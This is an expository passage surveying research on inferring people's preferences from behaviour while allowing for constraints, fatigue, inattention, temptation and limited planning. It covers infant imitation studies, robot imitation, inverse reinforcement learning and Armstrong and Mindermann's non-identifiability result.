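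Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, applied the method to a simplified version of the head-touch experiment. They replaced the lamp with a grid on which an agent took curved paths to its goal. When an obstacle explained the curves, the model predicted that the agent would go straight in a later test. When nothing was in the way, the model inferred that the agent wanted to pass through a particular point and predicted another curve. The researchers also showed 16 adults an animated mouse that always ran to its cheese through the same unmarked spot. With each run, the adults became more confident that the mouse would go that way again.

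A maze experiment from the 2009 paper shows more directly that adults take visible constraints into account. Sixteen people watched a dot move around a wall and judged which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the wall was solid, the path fitted two of the goals about equally well until the dot passed the wall. When the wall had a gap leading towards one of those goals, people thought that goal much less likely, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. Baker and colleagues found that a version of inverse planning in which the agent sometimes changes its goal closely reproduced these judgements.

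### Constraints the learner cannot see

Now suppose that the adult's hands are full but the learner does not notice. It uses a cost of 1 for her hand instead of 6, so it puts the probability that she values using her head at 0.65 instead of 0.21, and it copies a head touch that the blanket fully explains. Each further demonstration makes the learner more confident in this mistake, and after three it is 99% sure.

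A learner can also make the opposite error. If it sees a blanket and wrongly assumes that the adult cannot use her hands, it will dismiss a head touch that had a purpose.

A learner who already knows the goal can use the same formula to infer a hidden constraint. Suppose a screen hides the adult's hands, the learner knows that she wants only to turn on the light, and there is a 20% chance that her hands are full. She then turns on the light with her head. She is eight times as likely to do this when her hands are full as when they are free, so the probability that they are full rises to 67%.

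Young children seem to make this kind of inference. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment with two puppets, one that preferred crackers to cookies and one that liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When an experimenter asked which puppet could not climb, children tended to pick the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but the one that preferred crackers needed some reason to settle for cookies, while the other would have taken the nearer snack anyway.

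If the learner knows neither the goal nor the constraint, a head touch could mean that the person's hands were full or that the person values using the head. With a prior of 0.2 for each, one head touch raises the probabilities to 0.47 for full hands and 0.44 for valuing the head. The learner copies only when the probability of a real benefit is above 0.5, so it uses its hand. It would have copied the head touch if it had not allowed for a constraint it could not see.

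*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests whether machines can connect a detour with a hidden obstacle. The benchmark contains 3,360 trials made from animated videos and modelled on infant experiments. In the trials on unobserved constraints, a simple shape jumps or swerves on its way to an object while a screen hides the middle of its path. In some videos, the screen then falls to reveal an obstacle that made the detour sensible. In others, it reveals nothing, or only a low wall or a wall with a doorway, so the detour wasted effort. The program has to rate the second kind of video as more surprising, and guessing would be right half the time.

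Shu and colleagues compared a program that had a built-in planner and physics simulator, and estimated the shape's rewards and costs, with a neural network that learned to predict paths from examples. When both had trained on all kinds of trials, the program with the planner scored 90% on unobserved constraints and the neural network scored 89%, close to the 92% of an individual human viewer. When the training data left out trials with unobserved constraints, the program with the planner still scored 87%, but the neural network fell to 73%.

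This supports building in the idea that agents weigh rewards against costs, at least when examples are scarce. But the test was easier than real observation, because both programs received the exact positions of the visible objects and neither had to suggest what might be behind the screen. They only had to judge whether the scene revealed behind it explained the path.

### Robots that ask what they would have done

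Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, avoid probabilities altogether. In their *cost difference model*, the robot imagines itself in the demonstrator's position, with the demonstrator's constraints, and plans its own way to the same result. It then compares the estimated energy cost of the demonstration with that of its plan:

ΔE = |E(observed) − E(planned)| × S

S is a weight that lets the robot discount actions leading up to a striking result, though Vanderelst and Winfield fixed it at 1 in their experiments. If ΔE is below a threshold, the goal and the constraints account for the behaviour, and the robot copies only the end result. If it is above the threshold, the robot adds the midpoint of the demonstration as a subgoal and plans again. It keeps adding points until its plan takes about as much effort as the demonstration, then pursues those subgoals from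 wherever it is.

With the lamp costs used above, an adult who uses her head when her hands are free incurs a cost of 3, whereas the robot would have incurred 1, a difference of 2. If her hands are full, the robot's best plan in her place is also to use the head, so the difference is zero. This explanation requires infants to come up with a head touch by themselves. Vanderelst and Winfield recognise that infants may not do so, but reply that a few do touch the lamp with their heads without having seen anyone do it.

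The model was tested on two small humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with path length as the cost function. The demonstrator took a detour to a target, either across open floor or around obstacles that blocked the direct route. The imitator copied the detour across open floor, passing through its midpoint. After seeing the detour around obstacles, it went straight to the target from its own starting point.

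In a further condition, the obstacles were present, but the researchers had programmed the demonstrator to follow the detour regardless. The imitator again ignored the detour, because it checks only whether the obstacles are enough to explain the path. It therefore drops the possibility that the detour had some other purpose, whereas the Bayesian learner would still give that possibility a probability of about 0.2 and could act on it if the stakes were high enough.

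In Vanderelst and Winfield's account, an odd action may have the hidden advantage of taking less effort than the robot estimated. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, the robot also copies actions that seem to take surprisingly little effort. In a second experiment, the researchers removed part of the imitator's map, so it took an unnecessary detour of its own. After watching the other robot cross the missing area, it adopted the shorter route, so copying removed a limitation in the learner.

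The model's weakness is that it compares only total costs. Suppose the floor to the right of a pillar is often wet, so a demonstrator always passes on the left, although both routes are equally short. The cost difference is zero, so the robot never learns to keep left, however many times it watches. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses included a preference for the left would assign that preference a higher probability after every pass.

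Household tasks are harder because there are so many possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model to suggest goals the demonstrator might have had, each written as a short program. One such program puts the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A motion planner then estimates how likely a roughly rational person with each goal would have been to act as the demonstrator did. The vision-language model uses these scores to revise its suggestions, and the cycle repeats.

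To produce the scores, the planner also generates other ways the demonstrator could have reached the same goal. A detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best, which is the reasoning behind the head touch. The planner applies softmax twice, first to the choice of an overall plan and then to the movements that carry it out. It also favours specific explanations. If a mug stays upright all the way to its coaster, and most easy ways of moving it would have tipped it, keeping it upright was probably part of the goal.

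Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on simulated tasks of sliding objects around a table. After three demonstrations of a task, it succeeded in 59% of trials with new objects and layouts, compared with 22% for a vision-language model without the planner's scores. On tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the success rates were 24% and 14%. The system then learned four long tidying tasks on a real robot arm, and identified the correct goal in three of them from a single demonstration. Its plans for new scenes were right 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scores, plans made after three demonstrations were right 10% of the time, although a variant that also withheld the reconstructed scene from the vision-language model did somewhat better.

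These are good results for learning from so few examples, but they provide little evidence about human limits. People recorded the real demonstrations by steering the robot's arm with a virtual-reality headset, so they had to work with the same arm as the learner. Zandonati and colleagues did not test what happens when a person does something awkward because of a constraint that the robot lacks.

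### Wrong costs and missing constraints

All of these methods depend on the learner knowing roughly how difficult each action is for the demonstrator. Suppose the learner sees the blanket but thinks the adult could let go of it easily, and so rates the difficulty of using a hand at 2 instead of 6. The learner then estimates a 0.47 probability that she values using her head, which is more than twice the earlier figure and just below the threshold for copying her. A learner could reach this estimate if the adult put on the blanket without seeming cold, as in the studies by Heimann and colleagues.

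The program with the built-in planner made a mistake of this kind in *AGENT*. In some trials the wall was low enough to jump over, but the program predicted that the shape would walk around it because it had learned the wrong values for how much effort each movement takes. In the version of the test that excluded this whole category from training, its accuracy on these trials was 75%, compared with 94% across the benchmark.

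People make similar mistakes about each other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that we may wrongly assume that a task is as easy for others as it is for us, and so conclude that someone who didn't help doesn't care, when helping would have been hard for them. An AI system that makes this assumption could make much larger errors, because what is easy for it differs so much from what is easy for a person. Suppose the clerk never looks up a supplier's credit record because the program takes ten minutes to open. An assistant that can read the record instantly, and assumes the clerk could too, will conclude that the firm has no use for the record.

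Even a learner with accurate costs can only consider constraints that someone has given it a way to represent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a constraint with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the demonstrator does. The system that Zandonati and colleagues built for the real arm can plan only picking, moving and placing. If someone pushes a pan across the table because it is too heavy to lift, the system cannot explain what happened because it has no pushing action.

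A learner may not notice that it has missed a constraint, because it can explain the demonstrator's behaviour by inventing a preference. If the learner's only hypothesis were that the adult wants the light, three head touches with apparently free hands would have a probability of about one in 590, which an engineer could treat as a warning. If the learner can also suppose that the adult values using her head, the probability rises to about one in seven, and the behaviour no longer looks strange.

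## Inferring fatigue, inattention and short planning from behaviour

A learner can see a physical constraint, such as a blanket, but it has to infer from behaviour that someone is tired, distracted or planning only two moves ahead. This is easiest when the limit causes random errors, because errors in different directions cancel out over many decisions. Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, so the learner needs a model of how the limit causes them.

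### Averaging out random slips

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with statistical models of their own judgement. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 questionnaire scores per patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on these scores that best predicted the ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the weighted scores matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did.

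The improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's had .31. But when Goldberg fitted the weights to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the copy was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that a formula is consistent and people are not. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions all lead a psychologist to rate the same scores differently on different days. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* likewise describes such formulas as correcting for the judge's inconsistency. The size of the correction follows from an equation that splits a judge's accuracy r into parts:

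r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weights, G is how closely the judge's weights agree with those, and Rₛ is how closely the judge sticks to their own weights. The last term, which contains C, covers anything useful the judge does that a weighted sum leaves out. The copy's accuracy is G·Rₑ, which for the typical psychologist was .68 × .46, or .31. The psychologist's own accuracy was lower because inconsistency (Rₛ = .77) reduced it to .24, and skills that the weights missed added back only a little under .05. If those skills had added more than about .07, the psychologist would have been more accurate than the copy.

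A formula that copies a judge sometimes does worse than the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgement tasks, including medical diagnosis, sales forecasts and student grades. They counted 42 tasks in which the formula did better, though several of those gains round to zero. The average gain was .07 overall, .12 for novices and only .03 for experts, and the range of plausible values for experts included zero.

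Neural networks can average out slips in much the same way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network used in large language models, to predict the next move in human chess games between players up to a maximum rating. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

They did this by changing how the network chooses among the moves it predicts. At a *temperature* of 1, it plays each move as often as the players would have. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect copy at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best of the players it copies, because its expected score is the average of theirs. In the network trained on players rated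 up to 1000, lowering the temperature to near zero raised the share of moves that a strong chess engine ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gains came mostly from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players make serious blunders at different moments.

A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that the stronger players' choices varied less in common positions, which fits this explanation. If most players make the same mistake in a position, choosing the most common move repeats that mistake.

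### Why shared limits remain

*Skill denoising* is the name that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses for this kind of improvement, and it works only if the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that n judges each make errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has this variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The part divided by n shrinks towards zero as more judges join. The shared part, ρσ², stays the same size however many there are.

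Suppose a clerk checks nine invoices in ten before four o'clock and one in ten afterwards. The few invoices left unchecked before four may be slips, and a learner that always copies the clerk's most common action would correct them by checking every invoice. After four, the most common action is to pay without checking, so the same learner would check none. Adding records from colleagues who work the same hours would not help.

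If three clerks work staggered shifts so that no two are tired at the same time, a majority vote removes the effect of fatigue even though every clerk gets tired. At any hour, two of them check 90% of invoices and one checks 10%, an average of 63%, so the majority vote is to check at every hour.

Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's psychologists did not remove the mistakes they shared. The average of all 29 ratings reached .35, and fitting weights to that average did not improve it, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But a simple formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others reached .44. Averaging had barely improved the weights. Their agreement with the best weights, G, was .68 for the typical psychologist and .72 for the group, so most of the psychologists' mistakes about which scores mattered were shared. Cronbach and Gleser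 had warned, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that a formula fitted to several judges keeps the misconceptions they share.

Averaging can also remove behaviour worth keeping, because it treats rare choices as mistakes. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists often assume instead that the person chose the best action given facts the observer cannot see. The clerk may skip checking an occasional morning invoice because the supplier has just phoned to confirm the amount. Both interpretations can lead to the same softmax formula, so a good fit does not show which is right. If the economists are right, a copy that checks every morning invoice has lost some of the clerk's knowledge.

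### False beliefs and temptation

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit is making a systematic error rather than a random one. A softmax learner would conclude that this person values smoking, and more days of smoking would make it more confident. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that a learner should consider specific ways in which people go wrong. Their program infers a person's preferences together with two possible limits, false beliefs and temptation.

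They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures how strongly the person favours the present. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the person takes the $100 instead.

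A *naive* planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* planner does. Evans and colleagues illustrate both on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. This is a poor route whatever she wanted, because she never reached the café and the other donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Like a head touch with free hands, her detour is informative because it takes extra effort. It makes sense only if she wants to reach the café and expects to give in to temptation on the direct route.

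The program uses a path like Alice's or Beth's to calculate the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, planning type and random noise. The result for Alice is that she either chose very randomly or planned naively. If she planned naively, she must prefer the café to the donut shop, but not strongly enough to walk past the donuts. For Beth, the possible explanations also include that she was heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café.

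In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. This near-even split only weakly supports the program's answer, but people who merely counted visits would mostly have chosen donuts.

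Other tests show that explanations of a walker's behaviour depend heavily on background information. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. Two smaller groups, who didn't have that information, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often. The program also ranked those explanations higher, because temptation accounts for the paths only if the walker's preferences fall within a narrow range.

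These experiments compare the program's guesses about an imaginary walker with people's guesses. They do not show that either is right about a real person's preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Stopping the search early

People can also know what they want and have accurate beliefs, yet fail to work out how to get it. Suppose someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star whenever the path to the orange one is hard to find. Softmax choice cannot explain this if the path lengths stay the same, because it does not account for how hard a good action is to find.

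Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, therefore assume that people run a known search procedure and stop before it has finished. The *inference budget* b is the number of steps they take before stopping. Since the learner cannot see b, it adds up the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action | values, b)

It then looks for the values and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most likely. This is computationally practical when the search has a usable answer after every step, because one 20-step run also gives the answers for all shorter budgets.

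Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes with five exits of different value. They simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method inferred these limits almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model, which found no clear difference between the five agents. This was a favourable test, because the researchers had generated the moves with the same kind of search that the method assumes. Even so, the method got more than half of the moves wrong, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to its mistaken estimates of how much the agents valued each exit.

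With real people, the gains in prediction were small. For chess, the researchers fixed the goal as winning and estimated only how long players searched. Their method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a method that fixed the search length and varied how much players relied on their first impressions. The estimated search lengths were still sensible, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. Time limits are especially useful evidence because they restrict thinking without changing what counts as winning.

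The method did not clearly improve predictions in a language game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must pick it out. Here the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret or choose a description. When the researchers grouped pairs of players by skill, the method identified the right colour 84.0% of the time and the softmax version 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the method was slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The inferred budgets again followed a plausible pattern, though. The weakest pairs apparently described colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener might misunderstand. An inferred limit can therefore be informative even when it does not improve predictions much.

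### A driver who does not notice ice

Planning further ahead does not help someone avoid a hazard they have not noticed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others were not there. The method infers from the driver's route which kinds of object the driver tends to overlook.

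In the model, the driver is more likely to attend to a set of objects if doing so leads to a better plan. The model subtracts one point for the mental effort of attending to each object, and a bias can make some kinds of object easier or harder to notice. The driver gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slips to one side 40% of the time. If the driver has a 10-point bias against noticing ice, noticing a patch has to improve the expected score by more than 11 points before the driver is more likely than not to see it. In one scene, a driver with this bias drives over one patch of ice but avoids another that could send the car into parked vehicles.

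An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner assumes the driver has seen everything, so it has to explain the route over the ice as a preference or as noise. Banerjee and colleagues trained such a learner on 100 simulated drives by an inattentive driver. They gave it the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and let it add rewards for driving on ice. It could also adjust its assumptions about how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about the future.

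The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver mostly crossed one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. None of the added rewards reproduced the inattentive driver's behaviour, because the driver was not attracted to ice. But the learner could add only a bonus for ice in general and another for ice between cones. A more flexible reward function, with a separate value for every action at every position, could match how often the driver took each action. This is an instance of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved observation alone cannot solve.

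Banerjee and colleagues used their method to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. In this model, drivers usually notice a parked car because hitting it would be so serious. This outweighs most biases, so the route shows little trace of them. Real drivers sometimes overlook serious hazards, so the model may be least reliable for the hazards that matter most.

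The researchers also tested the method on ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. They simulated drivers that attended to only one other vehicle at a time, and recovered three biases from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The surrounding traffic came from the recordings, but no human was driving the car under study. The researchers gave the method the true rewards in advance, so they have not yet tested whether it can infer inattention and values at the same time.

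### How far ahead pedestrians and drivers look

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of people's behaviour to infer a reward function and how far ahead people plan. In a simulated street, 52 people tried to cross between moving cars within 30 seconds. In a driving game, 47 others overtook cars on a three-lane road. The researchers assumed that how far ahead people look depends on the situation and can change even within a single crossing.

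Their method trains four planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. In the driving game, the planners looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. Each planner uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards beyond that point. A separate network then chooses how much weight to give each planner in each situation to match what people did.

The method predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of drivers' actions on crossings and drives it had not trained on. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Part of the improvement came from letting foresight change from moment to moment, since a version that kept it fixed within each crossing or drive predicted 61.7% and 67.5%. Plain behavioural cloning did better than all of them, with 68.9% and 79.4%. The method is meant to separate what people want from how they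 plan, and an engineer who only wants to predict people would do better with behavioural cloning.

Allowing for limited foresight changed the inferred rewards very little. Their average correlation with the rewards from the standard method was about .75 for pedestrians and .86 for drivers, only slightly lower than the correlation between repeated runs of the new method. The change was small partly because the new method learns the rewards while giving all four planners equal weight, and estimates how far ahead people look only afterwards. If it then finds that people are short-sighted near a moving car, that finding cannot change the inferred rewards.

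Kim and colleagues compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses and found weak links to anxiety and impulsivity. Less varied foresight went with greater anxiety, but this link was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for performance. More impulsive people showed a larger change in foresight near other vehicles, towards shorter planning in the street and longer planning on the highway, but only the highway result was statistically significant. These links suggest that inferred foresight may reflect something about people, but they don't show that it measures how far ahead anyone was looking. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the same person's inferred foresight shrinks under time pressure.

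### Assuming the wrong limit

All these methods depend on someone choosing which limits to include. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when that choice is wrong by simulating people with known rewards and biases. With real people, they could not have checked the answers against an independent record of what those people wanted.

The researchers started with the standard equation for planning, which adds the reward from an action to the value of what is likely to follow. They then changed one part at a time. Lowering the weight on the future simulated a short-sighted person, while raising the probability of good outcomes simulated an optimist. Other changes produced people who overestimated their control over events, or who gave losses more weight than gains. For each simulated person, the learner calculated the probability of every possible reward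 function, assuming either the person's actual bias or ordinary softmax noise.

The softmax learner often did worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its original beliefs. For example, suppose someone can see only four steps ahead and walks to a nearby café three times, although there is a restaurant six steps away that they would prefer. The learner begins with even odds on which place is better, and assumes that the difference in reward is 2 either way. If it assumes the person considered both places, each visit multiplies the odds in favour of the café by 7.4. After three visits, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong place. A learner that accounted for the four-step limit would have stayed at even odds.

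In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness, still did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. This is encouraging, since nobody is likely to measure a real person's planning horizon exactly. The finding is less help when the learner's model leaves out the relevant kind of limit altogether.

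Suppose the clerk never notices changes to a supplier's bank details because the program shows them in small print at the bottom of the screen. A learner that allows only for fatigue will treat what the clerk does in the morning as a guide to what the clerk cares about. The clerk ignores the bank details in the morning too, so the learner concludes that they don't matter. Correcting for fatigue makes the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion, because it relies more on the morning behaviour, which inattention distorts.

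### When a known limit helps

Chan and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that a learner can sometimes infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one simulation, a driver approaches two cars and can either merge between them or pass them by going off the road. A driver who plans seven steps ahead always merges, however much they value speed, so the learner can infer almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road if they value speed enough, and otherwise merges.

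The learner considered four possible reward functions, so it began by giving the true one a 25% chance. That probability was still about 25% after the learner watched the driver with the longer horizon, but it reached about 50% on a typical trial after the learner watched the driver with the shorter horizon. The shorter-horizon driver's mistake was informative because it depended on what the driver wanted.

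Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small randomly generated environments for most of the biases they tried. Random noise can help for the same reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference. A softmax chooser makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference is.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. The learner wants to know how the person trades off two kinds of mistake, which for the clerk are making an unnecessary check and making a wrong payment. An obviously wrong invoice reveals little about this trade-off, because almost anyone would check it. Doubtful invoices are more informative, because whether the clerk checks them depends on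 how bad each mistake seems. The paper proves that uncertain decisions make the trade-off easier to identify, and that they can reveal it exactly even when the person does not decide optimally.

The advantage exists only if the learner knows how the person goes wrong, so it is not a reason to prefer tired or short-sighted teachers. A learner that mistook the short-sighted driver for a far-sighted one would have to find another explanation for the trip off the road. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately act short-sightedly when showing a robot what they want, but did not test this with people.

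### Fatigue that builds up over a working day

None of these models includes fatigue that grows over hours of work and fades with rest. In the program by Evans and colleagues, a person's tendency to give in to temptation stays fixed. Jacob and colleagues draw a new budget at every step, regardless of how much thinking the person has already done. The driver in the study by Banerjee and colleagues chooses what to attend to once, at the start of each drive. Kim and colleagues let foresight change from moment to moment, but it depends on the traffic and not on how long the person has been playing.

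The inference-budget model comes closest to modelling fatigue. Jacob and colleagues use it to estimate a separate distribution of budgets for each time limit in chess, and an engineer could do the same for each hour of a shift. If people's goals and the difficulty of the work stayed the same, the estimates would show how much less people think late in the shift, but not whether tiredness was the cause.

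A fuller model would include a level of fatigue that rises while the clerk works and falls during breaks. If each unit of fatigue lowers the log-odds of a check by one, fatigue has to reach 4.4 by half past four to fit the clerk's records, which takes the log-odds from 2.2 to −2.2. If half an hour's rest then halves the fatigue, the log-odds rise to zero and the clerk should check about 50% of invoices straight after the break. The break should make no difference if the clerk is skipping checks because late invoices matter less, or to leave on time.

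Ordinary records are unlikely to show whether fatigue explains the clerk's behaviour, even if they include breaks. People tend to take a break when they are most tired or when work is slow, so what happens afterwards may not be due to the rest. The firm would need to schedule some breaks at random and hold back a random selection of morning invoices until late afternoon, so that the clerk handled comparable work when fresh and when tired. Varying starting times would help to separate the effect of hours worked from that of the time of day. The firm would have to do this for weeks with the same people, because one bad afternoon could have many causes.

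An independent measure of tiredness, such as a short reaction test several times a day, would make the conclusion much stronger. Without one, the learner uses the drop in checks both to infer that the clerk is tired and to decide how tiredness affects the work. The food-safety records had no such measure, though they showed the order of each inspector's visits. Hospital records might be another source, because physicians' shifts often start at different hours and their notes are timestamped.

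## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from limits

A moderator reviews reported posts on a social network, approving 60% of the borderline ones early in a shift and 90% late in it. Suppose each borderline post has a harm score from 0 to 100, with equal numbers of posts at every score and the same mix all day. Early in the shift the moderator removes posts that score above 60, and late in the shift only those above 90. A company training an AI system on these decisions must decide what the system should do with posts that score between 60 and 90.

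The moderator's standards may stay the same throughout the shift while the moderator gets tired. Removing a post means finding the rule it breaks and writing a reason, so a tired moderator lets more posts through. In that case the system should remove every post above 60 at any hour. Or the moderator's standards may loosen, because after hours of reading the moderator realises that remarks that looked vicious at nine o'clock are how friends on this network tease each other. In that case the system should use the late standard all day. If the moderator reviews 200 borderline posts late in the shift, the two explanations lead to different decisions on 60 of those posts.

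A learner cannot choose between such explanations by observation alone, as the clerk's invoices showed. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies the stronger claim that a learner can infer nothing about people's values without assumptions about how they go wrong.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has a perfect model of the environment and the person's full policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Observing the person for longer therefore cannot add any information. The only remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

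Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. The moderator's decisions are therefore compatible with wanting to protect users, wanting to upset them, or caring only about the weather, if we allow any planner, however strange.

Three of the possible splits are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, because they fit the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing.

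| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the moderator did, 0 for anything else | The moderator wanted exactly these decisions and never made a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the moderator did, 0 for anything else | The moderator wanted to do anything else and failed every time |
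| Produces the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The moderator wants nothing and acts out of habit |

Any sensible explanation of behaviour has an exact opposite that fits equally well. Suppose the moderator wants to protect users but makes more mistakes as they get tired. The same decisions could come from someone who wants to harm users but plans so badly that they mostly protect them, and who fails less often as the shift goes on.

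Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inferring rewards, but those cause fewer problems. Some don't change which action is best, such as whether every reward is doubled. Others disappear if the learner can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The split between planner and reward stays ambiguous in any number of environments, because an odd planner can account for whatever the person does in the new ones.

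This ambiguity can lead to *regret*, which is how much worse the learner does, by the person's true reward function, than it could have done. Suppose a post is worth 1 if the system handles it correctly and −1 if it doesn't, and the system cannot tell whether to approve or remove it. Either action risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin gives an average reward of 0, and so an average regret of 1, whichever action is right.

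Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-workers to show that this holds generally. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the maximum. This is the bound they prove, although their introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal. The result covers only the worst case, so it shows that the learner cannot rule out a large loss but does not show how likely one is.

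### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether a learner could do the same. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy π in every explanation that fits the behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than that. For example, "the moderator wanted exactly this" requires only the program for π and a few extra lines that give a reward of 1 for matching it and pick the action with the highest reward.

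A sensible explanation needs more information than a degenerate one, because it has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a real person's biases would need the size of effects like this for every kind of decision, which is an enormous amount of detail. A learner that prefers short explanations will therefore tend to choose a degenerate one.

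Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The proof that degenerate explanations are among the simplest requires a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. Without that requirement, someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they give arguments for this but no proof. Even if the conjecture were false, the learner would still face the sensible explanation's exact opposite, which is only a couple of minus signs longer. The learner therefore could not use simplicity to distinguish a moderator who is trying to protect users and doing it poorly from one who is trying to harm them and doing that poorly.

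Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three in the table, but not an explanation that uses one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

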